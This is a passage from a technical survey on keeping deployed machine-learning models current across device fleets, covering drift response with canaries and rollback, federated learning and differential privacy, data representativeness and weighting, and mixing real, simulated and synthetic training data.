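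The theory closest to a device fleet is in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues, 2025), which models a provider that trains centrally and sends models to devices that can't retrain. The devices keep the last version they received, so their losses lag behind the provider's. Beytur and colleagues proved that the provider should train at full speed right after a change and later stop if, the longer conditions have lasted, the less time they have left on average, as with roadworks that have a deadline. This policy can be wrong if the average time left instead increases the longer conditions have lasted. The proof also assumes that data from the new conditions is available immediately, which isn't the case when labels are delayed.

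*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that estimates the current risk by checking a sample of labelled predictions. It then chooses a response, ranging from recalibrating the model's scores to retraining or rollback. These responses use different amounts of resources, and the controller must keep within a budget and observe waiting periods after the more drastic ones.

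### A trial of retraining, alerts and rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of these responses. Their policy, called RAR, retrains only if three gates are open:

- A detector has found drift.
- At least 70% of the examples in the planned training window have labels.
- The current model has lost a set amount of accuracy, 5 points by default, compared with a period before the drift.

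If the detector fires but another gate is closed, RAR sends an alert. A retrained model goes through two canary stages, which are trials on live inputs. The study simulated one model at a time, so the canary is a share of predictions rather than a group of devices. In the first stage, the candidate handles 20% of inputs until 300 of its predictions have labels. In the second, it handles all inputs until 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. RAR rolls back if the candidate does clearly worse than the old model, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or is receiving corrupted inputs.

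After a rollback, RAR enters one of two hold states. A rollback caused by corrupted data leads to a hard hold, which blocks retraining for up to 5,000 predictions but ends early once 200 inputs in a row have been clean. A rollback caused by a poor candidate leads to a soft hold of 1,500 predictions, which can end sooner if accuracy falls severely.

When labels arrive 800 predictions late, the whole cycle takes about 6,390 predictions. If conditions change again during that time, the new model is out of date when it replaces the old one.

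The trial used 13 data streams. Eight were real, covering electricity prices, forest cover, weather, flight delays, poker hands and three sets of insect recordings. The other five were real streams with added drift or corruption. The six baselines were:

- never responding
- retraining on a schedule
- retraining whenever ADWIN fired
- sending alerts only
- ADWIN retraining with a canary
- ADWIN retraining only when the expected saving exceeded the price

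RAR did not beat the other policies on most streams, although Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted it would. When one retrain counted against utility as much as one error, either scheduled or ADWIN retraining had the highest or joint highest average utility on every stream. With that weighting, removing the canary from RAR raised its utility on 11 of the 13 streams, because the canary had been rejecting many candidates that would have helped. Removing it also removed rollback, since every rollback in RAR starts from a canary stage. Adding a canary to plain ADWIN retraining also lowered utility on 11 streams.

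RAR did better when each retrain carried a large penalty, counted in errors. On four streams, it beat scheduled retraining, ADWIN retraining and no response across the same range of penalties. The narrowest of these ranges ran from 237 to 961 errors per retrain, and the penalty of 500 used in the earlier example falls inside all four. Four other streams had no such range, and on five, whether there was one depended on which inputs the canary happened to receive. The baseline that weighed savings against the penalty was harder to beat. At 100 errors per retrain, RAR did better than this baseline on five streams and worse on eight.

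RAR's most disappointing result came in the corruption test, where rollback is supposed to help most. On flight-delay data with the hard-to-detect fault, RAR rolled back a candidate in 22 of 30 runs after the fault began. It still made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than plain ADWIN retraining, a gap of nearly 5% of the stream. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the label gate, which left RAR's candidates with up to 30% less training data, and to a learning algorithm that handled flight numbers badly.

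Some of RAR's caution was useful. On the four streams with added drift, before that drift began, RAR retrained between one eighth and about one third as often as ADWIN retraining did. The two hold states showed no benefit in the planned test. On a stream that Sadeghian and colleagues built afterwards to bring out the difference, RAR averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a version with a single fixed waiting period. This result shows that the design can work, but not how often it would.

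### When errors don't all cost the same

These results show that a canary delays good updates as well as bad ones. But the experiments counted every error equally, so they don't show that developers of cars or medical devices should skip the canary.

Suppose a new driving model prevents 2,000 needless stops and causes three collisions. It is better than the old model by 1,997 errors if all errors count equally, but worse by the equivalent of 28,000 needless stops if a collision is as bad as 10,000 of them. The formula can weight each type of error differently, but Sadeghian and colleagues didn't test this, and they say it could change the ranking of policies.

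Irreversible harm is a harder problem for the formula because later correct predictions can offset earlier mistakes in its total, but a rollback can't undo an injury. A developer can first set a limit, such as requiring tests to rule out any meaningful rise in collisions, and then use net utility only to choose among the updates that pass.

The study isn't strong evidence for canaries either. Adding a canary to ADWIN retraining reduced the largest temporary fall in accuracy on only 6 of the 13 streams. All the streams were tabular data, and the canary's first stage used the candidate model for a fifth of all predictions, a much larger share than a cautious carmaker would choose.

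Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose the current model causes one serious injury a month and the candidate would halve that. Delaying full release for a two-week trial on a few cars would then lead to about a quarter of an injury more, on average, than releasing immediately. Suppose also that the candidate may have a hidden fault that would injure ten people before anyone stopped it, and that the trial would catch it. If the chance of such a fault is 5%, the trial prevents half an injury on average and is worth the delay. If the chance is 1%, the trial prevents a tenth of an injury, and the developer should release the update sooner.

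## Collecting data from users' devices and checking whom it represents

A developer retraining a model needs recent examples, and the fleet is usually the best place to get them. But some users refuse to share data, some devices are too old or too poorly connected to send any, and recording software captures only what its developers designed it to capture. The devices that contribute data can therefore differ from the rest of the fleet, even though the whole fleet receives the model trained on that data.

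### How data leaves a device

Developers use several methods, often together:

- **Random sampling.** Each device records a fixed share of its inputs, such as one minute of driving in every 1,000, whatever happens in that minute.
- **Event triggers.** The device uploads a recording when something specified happens, such as hard braking or a prediction with low confidence.
- **User reports.** Someone taps a thumbs-down or marks a page as a scam.
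- **Opt-in recording.** Users agree to let the developer keep samples, such as voice clips, which staff can then label.
- **Federated learning.** Devices send model changes instead of raw data.
- **Aggregate statistics.** Devices answer a narrow question and the developer sees only totals. Sun and Sun (2024), in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, describe how Google finds words missing from the dictionary of Gboard, its phone keyboard, in this way.

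Triggers save bandwidth but overrepresent the events they select. Suppose a fleet drives for 1,000,000 minutes, 2,000 of which include hard braking. The cars upload all 2,000 of those minutes and a random 1 in 1,000 of the rest, about 1,000 more. Hard braking then appears in two thirds of the recordings but only 0.2% of the driving. The developer can correct for this by counting each random recording 1,000 times. Without the random recordings, the developer could not tell how common anything else was.

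Some failures never trigger data collection. If a voice assistant doesn't recognise its wake word in a particular accent, it registers no request and has nothing to upload.

### One round of federated learning

Federated learning suits examples that are too private to upload, such as what people type. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, set out how Google ran it on Android phones:

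1. A phone checks in with the server when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi.
2. The server picks phones at random from those that have checked in, typically a few hundred, and tells the others to try again later. It picks about 30% more than it needs, because 6% to 10% drop out and others are too slow.
3. The server sends each chosen phone the current shared model and instructions for training it.
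4. The phone trains its copy on examples stored locally. These might be suggestions that an app displayed, with a note of whether the user accepted them.
5. The phone sends back the resulting change to the model. With an optional protocol called secure aggregation, phones first encrypt their changes so that the server can read only the sum across many phones.
6. The server averages the changes and applies the result to the shared model. If too few phones report in time, it abandons the round.

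The average normally weights each phone by its number of examples. If a phone with 300 examples moves a parameter up by 0.2 and a phone with 100 examples moves it down by 0.2, the shared parameter moves up by 0.1. Heavy users therefore have more influence on the model than light users.

Google trained a next-word model for Gboard over 3,000 such rounds in five days, using 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. The model's top suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for an older statistical model.

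### Who is missing from the data

Whom the data represents depends first on who agrees to share it. Suppose a fleet has equal numbers of younger and older users, and 40% of the younger users agree but only 10% of the older ones. Younger users will supply 80% of the data, assuming everyone who agrees contributes equally.

Hardware also limits whose data is collected. Google's 2019 system ran only on phones with a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. Bonawitz and colleagues also acknowledged that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection. They relied on live trials of the finished model to reveal any resulting bias, and hadn't seen a problem. However, a trial that reports only averages could easily miss harm to a small group.

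The time of day also affects which phones take part. Most phones charge at night, and *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), another account of Gboard's training, found that phones taking part during the day came from a different population. The model's loss tended to rise during the day and fall at night. One possible reason is that a phone charging at midday is more likely to be an old one with a worn battery.

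The rules for running rounds can add to the bias. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a simple design in which a server that needs M reports waits until M/(1 − d) phones are available, where d is the expected share of phones that drop out. With M = 100 and d = 0.1, that is about 111 phones. If only 90 are available in the afternoon, no round starts and none of them contributes. If 100,000 are available at night, each has roughly a 0.1% chance of joining a given round. If the server closes the round as soon as the hundredth report arrives, slow phones will tend to be excluded at any hour.

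User reports mostly reflect the people who send the most of them. Suppose 100 enthusiasts in a fleet of 10,000 users each send 50 reports, and one in ten of the other 9,900 users sends a single report. The enthusiasts are 1% of users but supply 83% of the reports. Counting at most one report per person would reduce their share to 9%, which is still well above their share of users. Ratings also favour whatever pleases people at the time, a concern raised about the thumbs-up data in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a cloud-served model.

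### Measured effects of uneven participation

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, recorded over one week when 136,000 phones were charging, idle and on Wi-Fi, and used the records to simulate federated training. By the time the model stopped improving, more than 30% of phones had never taken part, and the most active 30% had done 81% of the computation. When the simulation used identical phones that were always available, the most active 30% did 54% of the computation.

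Realistic conditions reduced accuracy by a relative 3.1% on average and 9.2% on real keyboard data. In one comparison on the keyboard data, accuracy fell from 8.15% to 7.47%. Nearly all the loss came from phones being in use, unplugged or off Wi-Fi, while slow hardware was the main reason phones failed to report in time. A training method designed to even out accuracy between users reduced the variance by 10.5% under ideal conditions but by only 3.7% under realistic ones, probably because it can't help people whose phones never take part.

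Yang and colleagues assigned the availability records to users' data at random, so their simulation leaves out any connection between when people charge their phones and what they type. The real effect on particular groups could therefore be larger.

The data collected from a phone can vary with its hardware. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses two weeks of movement records from 53,253 phones on one network in a European capital, sorted into three tiers by age, price and speed. People with high-tier phones moved around more and produced more data, averaging 155 points per trajectory compared with 99 for the low tier.

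They then trained a model to predict each phone's next location, and measured unfairness as the share of variation in prediction error explained by the phone's tier. Developers sometimes leave slow phones out of training to save time. Here, leaving out the low tier increased unfairness by 16% but barely changed the average error (737.7 metres, compared with 737.3). Using equal numbers from each tier reduced unfairness by 34% and lowered the average error slightly, to 730.7 metres.

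When the developer doesn't know the tiers, it can help to use FedProx, a method that penalises local training for moving far from the shared model. FedProx reduced unfairness by 21%. Combining it with equal numbers reduced unfairness by 20%, less than equal numbers alone, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other fleets. The experiment also divided the phones into three large groups that each trained on pooled data, which is simpler than training on thousands of separate phones.

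Training on all the data in one place gave the lowest median error, but its unfairness was 7% worse than that of ordinary federated training. This suggests that the unfairness came mainly from whose data was in the training set, and that a developer who collects all the data in a data centre has the same problem.

### Differential privacy

Federated learning keeps the raw examples on the device, but someone who sees the model changes may still be able to work out what was in them. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a result. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

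P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. With ε = 2 and δ = 0.000001, including one person's data can raise the probability of a result to at most about 7.4 times what it would be without that data, plus one in a million. To achieve this, the developer caps how much each person can affect the result, then adds random noise in proportion to the cap.

The accuracy of a count depends heavily on where the noise is added. Suppose 100 of 10,000 phones have encountered a certain word. If the noise is added on the phones, each one might report its true answer half the time and otherwise answer yes or no at random. This gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The developer can correct for the random answers, but the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 87 phones, almost as large as the number being measured. If the server instead collects true answers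 and adds noise only to the total, the same ε requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 phones, but users have to trust the server with their true answers.

The definition also depends on what counts as one person's data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which the protected unit is a single upload, so someone who uploads ten times has weaker protection overall than someone who uploads once. Google plans to let developers protect larger units, such as everything a user uploads in a week.

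### How Google and Apple collect data now

According to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), all of Gboard's production language models that learn from user data now use federated learning with differential privacy. Google also uses small models trained this way to score synthetic text, giving more weight to samples that resemble what people type.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports how many phones the older method missed when Google trained a Japanese model over 38 days. During that time, 35.5 million phones were at some point charging, on Wi-Fi and available for training, but only 8.5 million (24%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received at least one but never completed one.

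Google's new system avoids most of this by moving the training to its servers. Phones encrypt their examples and upload them once. The server can decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that can prove what program it is running and whose memory the operator can't read. Before uploading, each phone checks that Google has published the permitted programs. For the Japanese model, Google received 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally.

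An English model trained in three weeks instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget (a measure of how much the result could reveal). In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the rate at which users changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same. Google still calls this method federated learning, although raw data now leaves the phone in encrypted form. An attacker might still learn something from timing or memory use.

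Under the new system, phones that can upload have a much more equal chance of contributing. The system doesn't help to include phones that are rarely charging and on Wi-Fi at the same time, or people who have opted out. A phone that first becomes available after training starts can't contribute until the next model.

Apple's *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes two methods that use only devices whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics. One method finds out what people request from Genmoji, which draws custom emoji from a description. Apple polls devices at random about whether they have seen a particular phrase. Devices sometimes give random answers, and Apple sets this noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it.

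For email, Apple writes synthetic messages and sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices. Each device compares these summaries with a few of the user's recent emails and reports the closest match, with privacy protection. Apple uses the synthetic messages that match most often to build training or test data. The resulting data should represent common kinds of email well and unusual ones poorly.

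Apple has also used federated learning to train a model that chooses which app should respond to a request such as "play music". Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, trained the model on explicit feedback from users. Before training, they ran a private count of how many devices had at least one usable example. The new model opened the right app without asking 89.86% of the time, up from 89.18%. They attribute the improvement mainly to more recent data. The count showed there was enough data to train on, but a total can't show whether the devices were typical.

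### Checking a sample against the fleet

A developer first has to define the target population, meaning the devices and situations in which the model must work. This could be just the current fleet, or also include a country where the product launches next month. The developer then divides the population into slices, such as phone types or languages, and compares each slice's share of the population with its share of the data. Developers can often get the fleet's shares from download records, because even devices that send no telemetry have to download their updates.

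If some slices are under-represented, the developer can give their records more weight:

weight = share of the target population / share of the data.

Suppose half the phones in a fleet are old and half are new, but 900 of 1,000 records come from new phones and 100 from old ones. Each new-phone record gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each old-phone record gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. With these weights, both halves of the fleet count equally in an average.

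The correction makes the average less precise, because half of it rests on 100 records. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so n_eff is 1,000,000/2,778, or 360. The weighted records give an estimate about as precise as 360 records drawn evenly from the fleet would. If the model's error rate is around 10%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, instead of the 0.9 that 1,000 evenly drawn records would give.

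We can also use the formula to decide which data to collect next. Adding 400 records from old phones would raise the effective size from 360 to 1,286. Adding 400 from new phones would raise it only to 371, and adding new-phone records alone could never raise it above 400.

The choice of target can matter as much as the data. Zanella and colleagues' sample matches the capital's phones, but the country as a whole has far fewer expensive ones:

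| Phone tier | Share in the capital, 2024 | Share nationwide, 2022 | Weight to match the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 48.5% | 16.2% | 0.33 |
| Mid | 29.4% | 43.2% | 1.47 |
| Low | 22.1% | 40.6% | 1.84 |

With these weights, the 53,253 phones have an effective sample size of about 37,000. (The comparison is approximate because the years differ and Zanella and colleagues sorted the national phones into tiers separately.) The sample is large, but every phone is from the capital, so weighting the data to match the country's mix of phones adds no information about how people travel in villages.

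Kish's formula assumes that the records are independent and vary about equally in every slice. If the 100 old-phone records came from only ten phones, and records from the same phone had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 18 independent records. The developer should therefore count devices as well as records.

### What weighting can't repair

If old phones send no records at all, their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, so the developer can only put limits on the fleet's error rate. Suppose 10% of a fleet never sends data and the model is wrong 5% of the time on the rest. The fleet's error rate could be anywhere from 4.5%, if the model is never wrong on the missing devices, to 14.5%, if it is always wrong on them. To narrow that range, the developer needs data from devices like these, for example by paying volunteers who own them or buying the same types of device for a laboratory.

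A problem is harder to notice when a slice's data comes from people who don't represent it. Suppose half the owners of old phones have no Wi-Fi at home, and the model is wrong 20% of the time for them and 10% of the time for the others. If all 100 old-phone records come from people with home Wi-Fi, the developer will estimate an error rate of 10% for old phones, when the true rate is 15%. Giving those records five times the weight doesn't change that estimate. Weighting by home Wi-Fi access would help only if the developer had measured it and had some records from people without home Wi-Fi.

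*Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026) proves a general version of this for federated learning. Suppose each reporting device i has a bias of c + bᵢ, where c is common to all of them. For any weights that add up to 1, the combined bias is

c + Σ wᵢbᵢ.

Choosing good weights can shrink the second term but never removes c. Comparing the devices can't identify c, because they all share it. The paper also shows that partial participation is harmless in its model when the server can see who takes part and participation is unrelated to the devices' biases. Participation in Yang and colleagues' simulation is independent in much the same way, but this may not be true of a real fleet.

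Weighting data by a convenient substitute can also make them look more representative than they are. Zanella and colleagues found that low-tier phones were only slightly more common in deprived neighbourhoods. The tiers' distributions of neighbourhood deprivation differed by 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). Balancing the data by phone tier would therefore do little to balance rich and poor areas.

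### When the model influences its own data

A deployed model can change the behaviour that the developer later records. Suppose that people typing a certain phrase want the word "meeting" next 60% of the time and "call" 40% of the time. The keyboard always suggests "meeting", and a quarter of the people who wanted "call" accept the suggestion anyway. The developer will then record "meeting" 70% of the time. A model trained on these records will also suggest "meeting", so the next records will show 70% again.

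Researchers call this performative prediction. Ordinary training assumes that the data comes from a fixed distribution, but here the distribution D(θ) depends on the parameters θ of the model that is running. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. The keyboard in this example is stable, and its predictions fit its own records well, but it overestimates how many people want "meeting". Repeated retraining can settle on such a model without ever correcting the overestimate.

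Something similar could happen with Apple's app selection. When the assistant asks which app to use, the user's choice provides a clear label. If it opens an app without asking and the user accepts a second-best choice, the record may look like a success. In a two-week trial on about 15 million devices, the new model asked users which app to use 15.6% less often. This is more convenient for users but may leave fewer clear labels for the next model.

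Recording a random share of all inputs can limit the problem, because the model's own scores then don't determine which inputs the developer sees. It would catch some of the confident mistakes that recording only low-confidence inputs would miss. But a random sample of the keyboard's records would still show "meeting" 70% of the time, because the suggestion had already influenced what people typed.

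To remove that influence, the developer has to vary what the model does. If the keyboard shows no suggestion on a random 1% of 100,000 occasions, about 60% of the 1,000 resulting records should show "meeting", with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal the 10-point gap. Leaving out a suggestion barely inconveniences users, but a carmaker can't make cars brake at random, so it has to rely more on simulation and on comparisons with devices that run an older model.

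### Weighing privacy against representativeness

Checking who is in the data usually requires giving up much less privacy than learning from rare users does. If the server adds the noise, a count might be off by one or two devices, which is accurate enough to show that old phones supply 10% of the records instead of 50%. The same noise matters more when the groups are small. Dividing 10,000 devices by region, language and phone type might leave ten in each group, and an error of one or two would then be a large part of the count.

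Some of the most important slices also depend on facts that developers don't usually have, such as users' disability or ethnicity, and collecting those facts creates a privacy risk. The work discussed at Apple's privacy workshop included a project by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, that explored using private statistics to check for bias across demographic groups (Apple, 2026).

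Training is harder to reconcile with privacy. In Ji and colleagues' simulations, a model trained without federated learning or differential privacy was 85.6% accurate. With both, accuracy was 85.2% when 10,000 devices joined each round and 83.0% when 1,000 did, partly because the smaller rounds also used less data. A large group can supply enough devices to protect its members' privacy with little loss of accuracy, but a small language community may never have that many. Capping each device's influence also shrinks the largest model changes, which may come from the people the current model serves worst.

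Collecting data at a higher rate from a small group exposes its members to more privacy risk. Suppose a fleet of 1,000,000 phones includes 10,000 old ones, and the developer wants 500 records each from old and new phones. It has to sample 5% of the old phones but only about 0.05% of the new ones, so the owner of an old phone is about 100 times as likely to have data collected. For routine features, it is probably better to openly ask a few hundred of those owners for data and pay them than to raise the sampling rate for all of them. Where a failure could injure someone, the developer needs data from every important group before release. If nobody in a group will provide it, the model shouldn't run for that group until other tests have covered it.

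## Combining data from different sources

Even a representative sample of the fleet's data may contain few examples of the situations where the model fails. Developers therefore add data from other sources, such as paid test drivers, public datasets, simulators and other kinds of device. The value of an extra million records depends largely on how different they are from the records the developer already has.

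### What a million records are worth

The formula that counted independent votes among similar models also works for similar records from one device, such as a commuter's daily recordings of the same junctions. If n devices each send m records, with a correlation of r between records from the same device and none between devices, the data is worth

n_eff = nm / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent records. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. Here are two sets of one million records, both with r = 0.05:

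| Devices | Records from each | Design effect | Worth in independent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.95 | about 19,600 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.95 | about 168,000 |

Spreading the same number of records over ten times as many devices raises n_eff more than eightfold. Recording twice as much on the original 1,000 devices would raise it only from about 19,600 to 19,800, and no amount of recording on those devices could raise it above n/r, or 20,000.

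Under these assumptions, the formula is exact for estimating an average, such as the share of trips that include rain. It is only a guide for training a neural network, which learns many things at once, each with its own r. For example, a commuter's recordings may show nearly identical road layouts but almost unrelated pedestrian behavior. A network may also need many similar examples to learn a precise movement.

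### Experiments that separate diversity from quantity

The clearest evidence comes from robot arms, because researchers can decide exactly where to record and how often. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people used a hand-held gripper to demonstrate two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each environment. The researchers trained models on 1 to 32 of these environment-object pairs, using various fractions of the demonstrations, and tested each model in eight new environments with new objects.

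The gap between a model's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of pairs. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or about 400 in total with 8 pairs, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. Four people then spent one afternoon collecting data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, using 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each. The robot succeeded in about 90% of trials in unfamiliar places. Each model learned only one short task, though, and more delicate tasks may need more demonstrations per pair.

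*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a model that controls wheeled, two-armed robots in people's homes. The researchers trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of unique samples for each version. Performance on four household chores generally improved with the number of locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes themselves.

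For driving, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured what happens when volume grows and the mix of conditions stays the same. They trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings from more than ten countries, with similar shares of motorway, night and wet-road driving at every size. The models predicted where the car would be three seconds later. From the fitted curve, they estimated how much more driving a further improvement would take:

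| Reduction in prediction error | Additional hours |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |

The same curve has a floor, which implies that unlimited data of this kind would reduce the error by less than 7%. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because an earlier fit predicted that about 4,800 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192. But the model was part of the limit, since a larger one reached the same accuracy with only about 3,000 hours.

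*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) provides only weak evidence for the claim in its title. Jaiswal compared a model trained on 63,000 driving scenarios from one dataset with a model trained on 63,000 from two. On recordings from Miami and Austin, the second model's score for "surprise" at what happened next was 16.5% lower. However, about three quarters of its training scenarios came from Miami and Austin, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of training on the test cities. Each model's score is also in its own internal units, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better predictions.

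### What each source supplies and distorts

| Source | What it supplies | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet | Real inputs to the devices that will run the model | Ordinary situations dominate, some users are missing, and the current model shapes what happens |
| Test drivers and operators | Chosen situations, extra sensors and careful labels | Professionals behave unlike customers, and visit few places |
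| Public datasets | Cheap data that other researchers have already examined | Few cities, different sensors and old recordings |
| Other device types | Many more environments and skills | Different bodies, camera positions and controls |
| Simulation | Dangerous events on demand, with exact labels | Simplified physics, images and human behaviour |
| Synthetic data | New variations on existing recordings | The generator's mistakes, and few of the cases it rarely produces |
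| Purchased data | Places and users that the fleet doesn't reach | Selection and labelling that the buyer may not be able to inspect |

Rare events show why developers need more than one source. If an event happens once per million miles, a developer needs about 3 million miles of driving for a 95% chance of recording it at least once, and about a billion miles for 1,000 examples. A hundred test cars each driving 200 miles a day would take 137 years to cover a billion miles. A million customers' cars each driving 30 miles a day would take about a month, if their software recognised the event and saved it. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would contain only about 200 examples, and several might come from the same roadworks.

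A developer can also give rare events a larger share of the training data than they have on the road. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios improved a driving model more than adding random ones. Their dataset covered 30,000 hours of driving, according to Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025).

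Waymo's report also describes a test of whether a car can learn from other drivers. The researchers trained models on the movements of surrounding road users, but not on the recording car's own path, and then tested the models on that path. Ten miles observed this way were worth two to three miles of demonstrated driving. Waymo's own cars made all the recordings, so the drivers they observed were in much the same traffic as those cars. Footage from unrelated vehicles might be worth less.

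Public datasets often cover only a few cities. *CROWD* (2026), which presents a collection of dashcam video, notes that web video can cover a much wider area. One collection of web video, OpenDV 2K, covers at least 244 cities in 40 countries. But the camera and the quality of the information about each recording vary from video to video.

The value of simulated data depends partly on the model that learns from it. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) reports tests on physical robots of models trained on real data alone, simulated data alone, equal amounts of both, and five times as much simulated data as real. Increasing the simulated share from equal to five times the real data raised one method's success rate from 0.6 to 0.8 on one task and from 0.3 to 0.5 on another. A different method never succeeded at either task with any of the mixtures.

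An image generator can make one city's recordings look like another's. *CityGen* (2026) describes one that changes the buildings, plants and light to suit the target city while following the layout on a detailed map. Training on these synthetic images can prepare a model for how a new city looks, but not for how people drive there.

### Sources that help and sources that hurt

In the first phase of training Black and colleagues' robot, 97.6% of the examples didn't show the target robots doing housework. They came from sources including robot arms fixed in place in people's homes, laboratory robots, and images and text from the web. Removing either the fixed-arm or the laboratory data made the robot significantly worse at its chores, and removing both made it worse still. Performance was also much worse when the robot was trained only on the target robots' housework data, from 104 locations.

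Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to how well the robot did the chores, but it made the robot significantly worse at picking up the right object when the instruction named a type of object absent from the robot data. A developer who tested only the chores might have discarded the web data. Removing data also shrank the training set, so these tests don't show how much of the loss came from reduced variety and how much from reduced volume.

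Other researchers have found that extra sources can do harm. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, combined data from many types of robot, about 180 million recorded steps after balancing, and concluded that indiscriminate mixing often makes a model worse. The way they described movements mattered too. "Five centimetres north" uses a fixed frame, while "five centimetres in the direction the gripper points" uses the robot's own. In one simulated benchmark, training on the mixed data first changed average success as follows:

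| How the data describes movement | Without the mixed data | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to a fixed frame | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Relative to the gripper | 81.9% | 84.5% |

These differences are small, and another version with no mixed data reached 85.0%. The mixed data helped more, by 6 to 8 points, when Wang and colleagues froze the part of the model that handles images and language.

*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of harm. Each robot's data produces a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's weights. If two robots' gradients point in opposing directions, a change that helps one hurts the other. Robots whose gradients agreed with the others' gained more from shared training (correlation of 0.815). Conflicts became more common as the researchers added more types of robot or more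 poor-quality demonstrations.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen et al., 2022) had found something similar in models that learn from images and their captions. It compared six public datasets and found that training a model on a combination of them could make it less robust than training it on the best one alone.

Badly chosen data from a familiar source can also hurt a model. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model that initially scored 72.0 out of 100. Adding 1,000 random clips raised the score to 75.8, while adding the 1,000 clips on which the model's predictions were least certain lowered it to 71.1. Those uncertain clips may be too unusual or ambiguous to teach the model much about ordinary driving.

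### Training on a model's own output

Synthetic data carries a further risk when a developer trains each new model on the output of the one before. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. In a simple case, a model estimates the mean and variance of 100 numbers from a bell curve, then generates 100 new numbers. The next model learns only from those. A sample is always less spread out around its own mean than around the true one, so with n numbers the estimated variance falls by an average of 1/n in each round, which is 1% here. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original, and extreme values have become much rarer.

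Keeping the old data almost removes the problem in this example. If every model learns from all the numbers so far, including the original 100, round k reduces the variance by an average fraction of only 1/(nk²). After 100 rounds, the expected variance is still about 98% of the original.

*Position* (2025), a paper about disputes over the term "model collapse", also distinguishes replacing real data with synthetic data from accumulating synthetic data alongside real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. Collapse typically appears within a few rounds if too little fresh real data is added in each round.

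*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that other models can still collapse severely. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), adding too much synthetic data can also leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a significantly larger error than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) treats it as a fall in performance on held-out data. A model could beat its predecessor and still count as collapsed under the first, stricter definition. In practice, a fleet developer with little real data from some region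 needs to know whether the synthetic data improves results on real cases from there.

The same paper on instruction tuning describes a method with several precautions. It generates many synthetic questions, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses and has a strong, verified labeller answer them. It also keeps all the earlier verified data and trains each new model from the same base model, so that one model's weights don't carry over to the next.

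Waymo's recordings of its own driverless cars are also partly a model's output. A new model trained only to copy the recorded steering would learn the earlier model's mistakes, except where the Critic detected them and Waymo substituted better driving.

### Choosing a mixture

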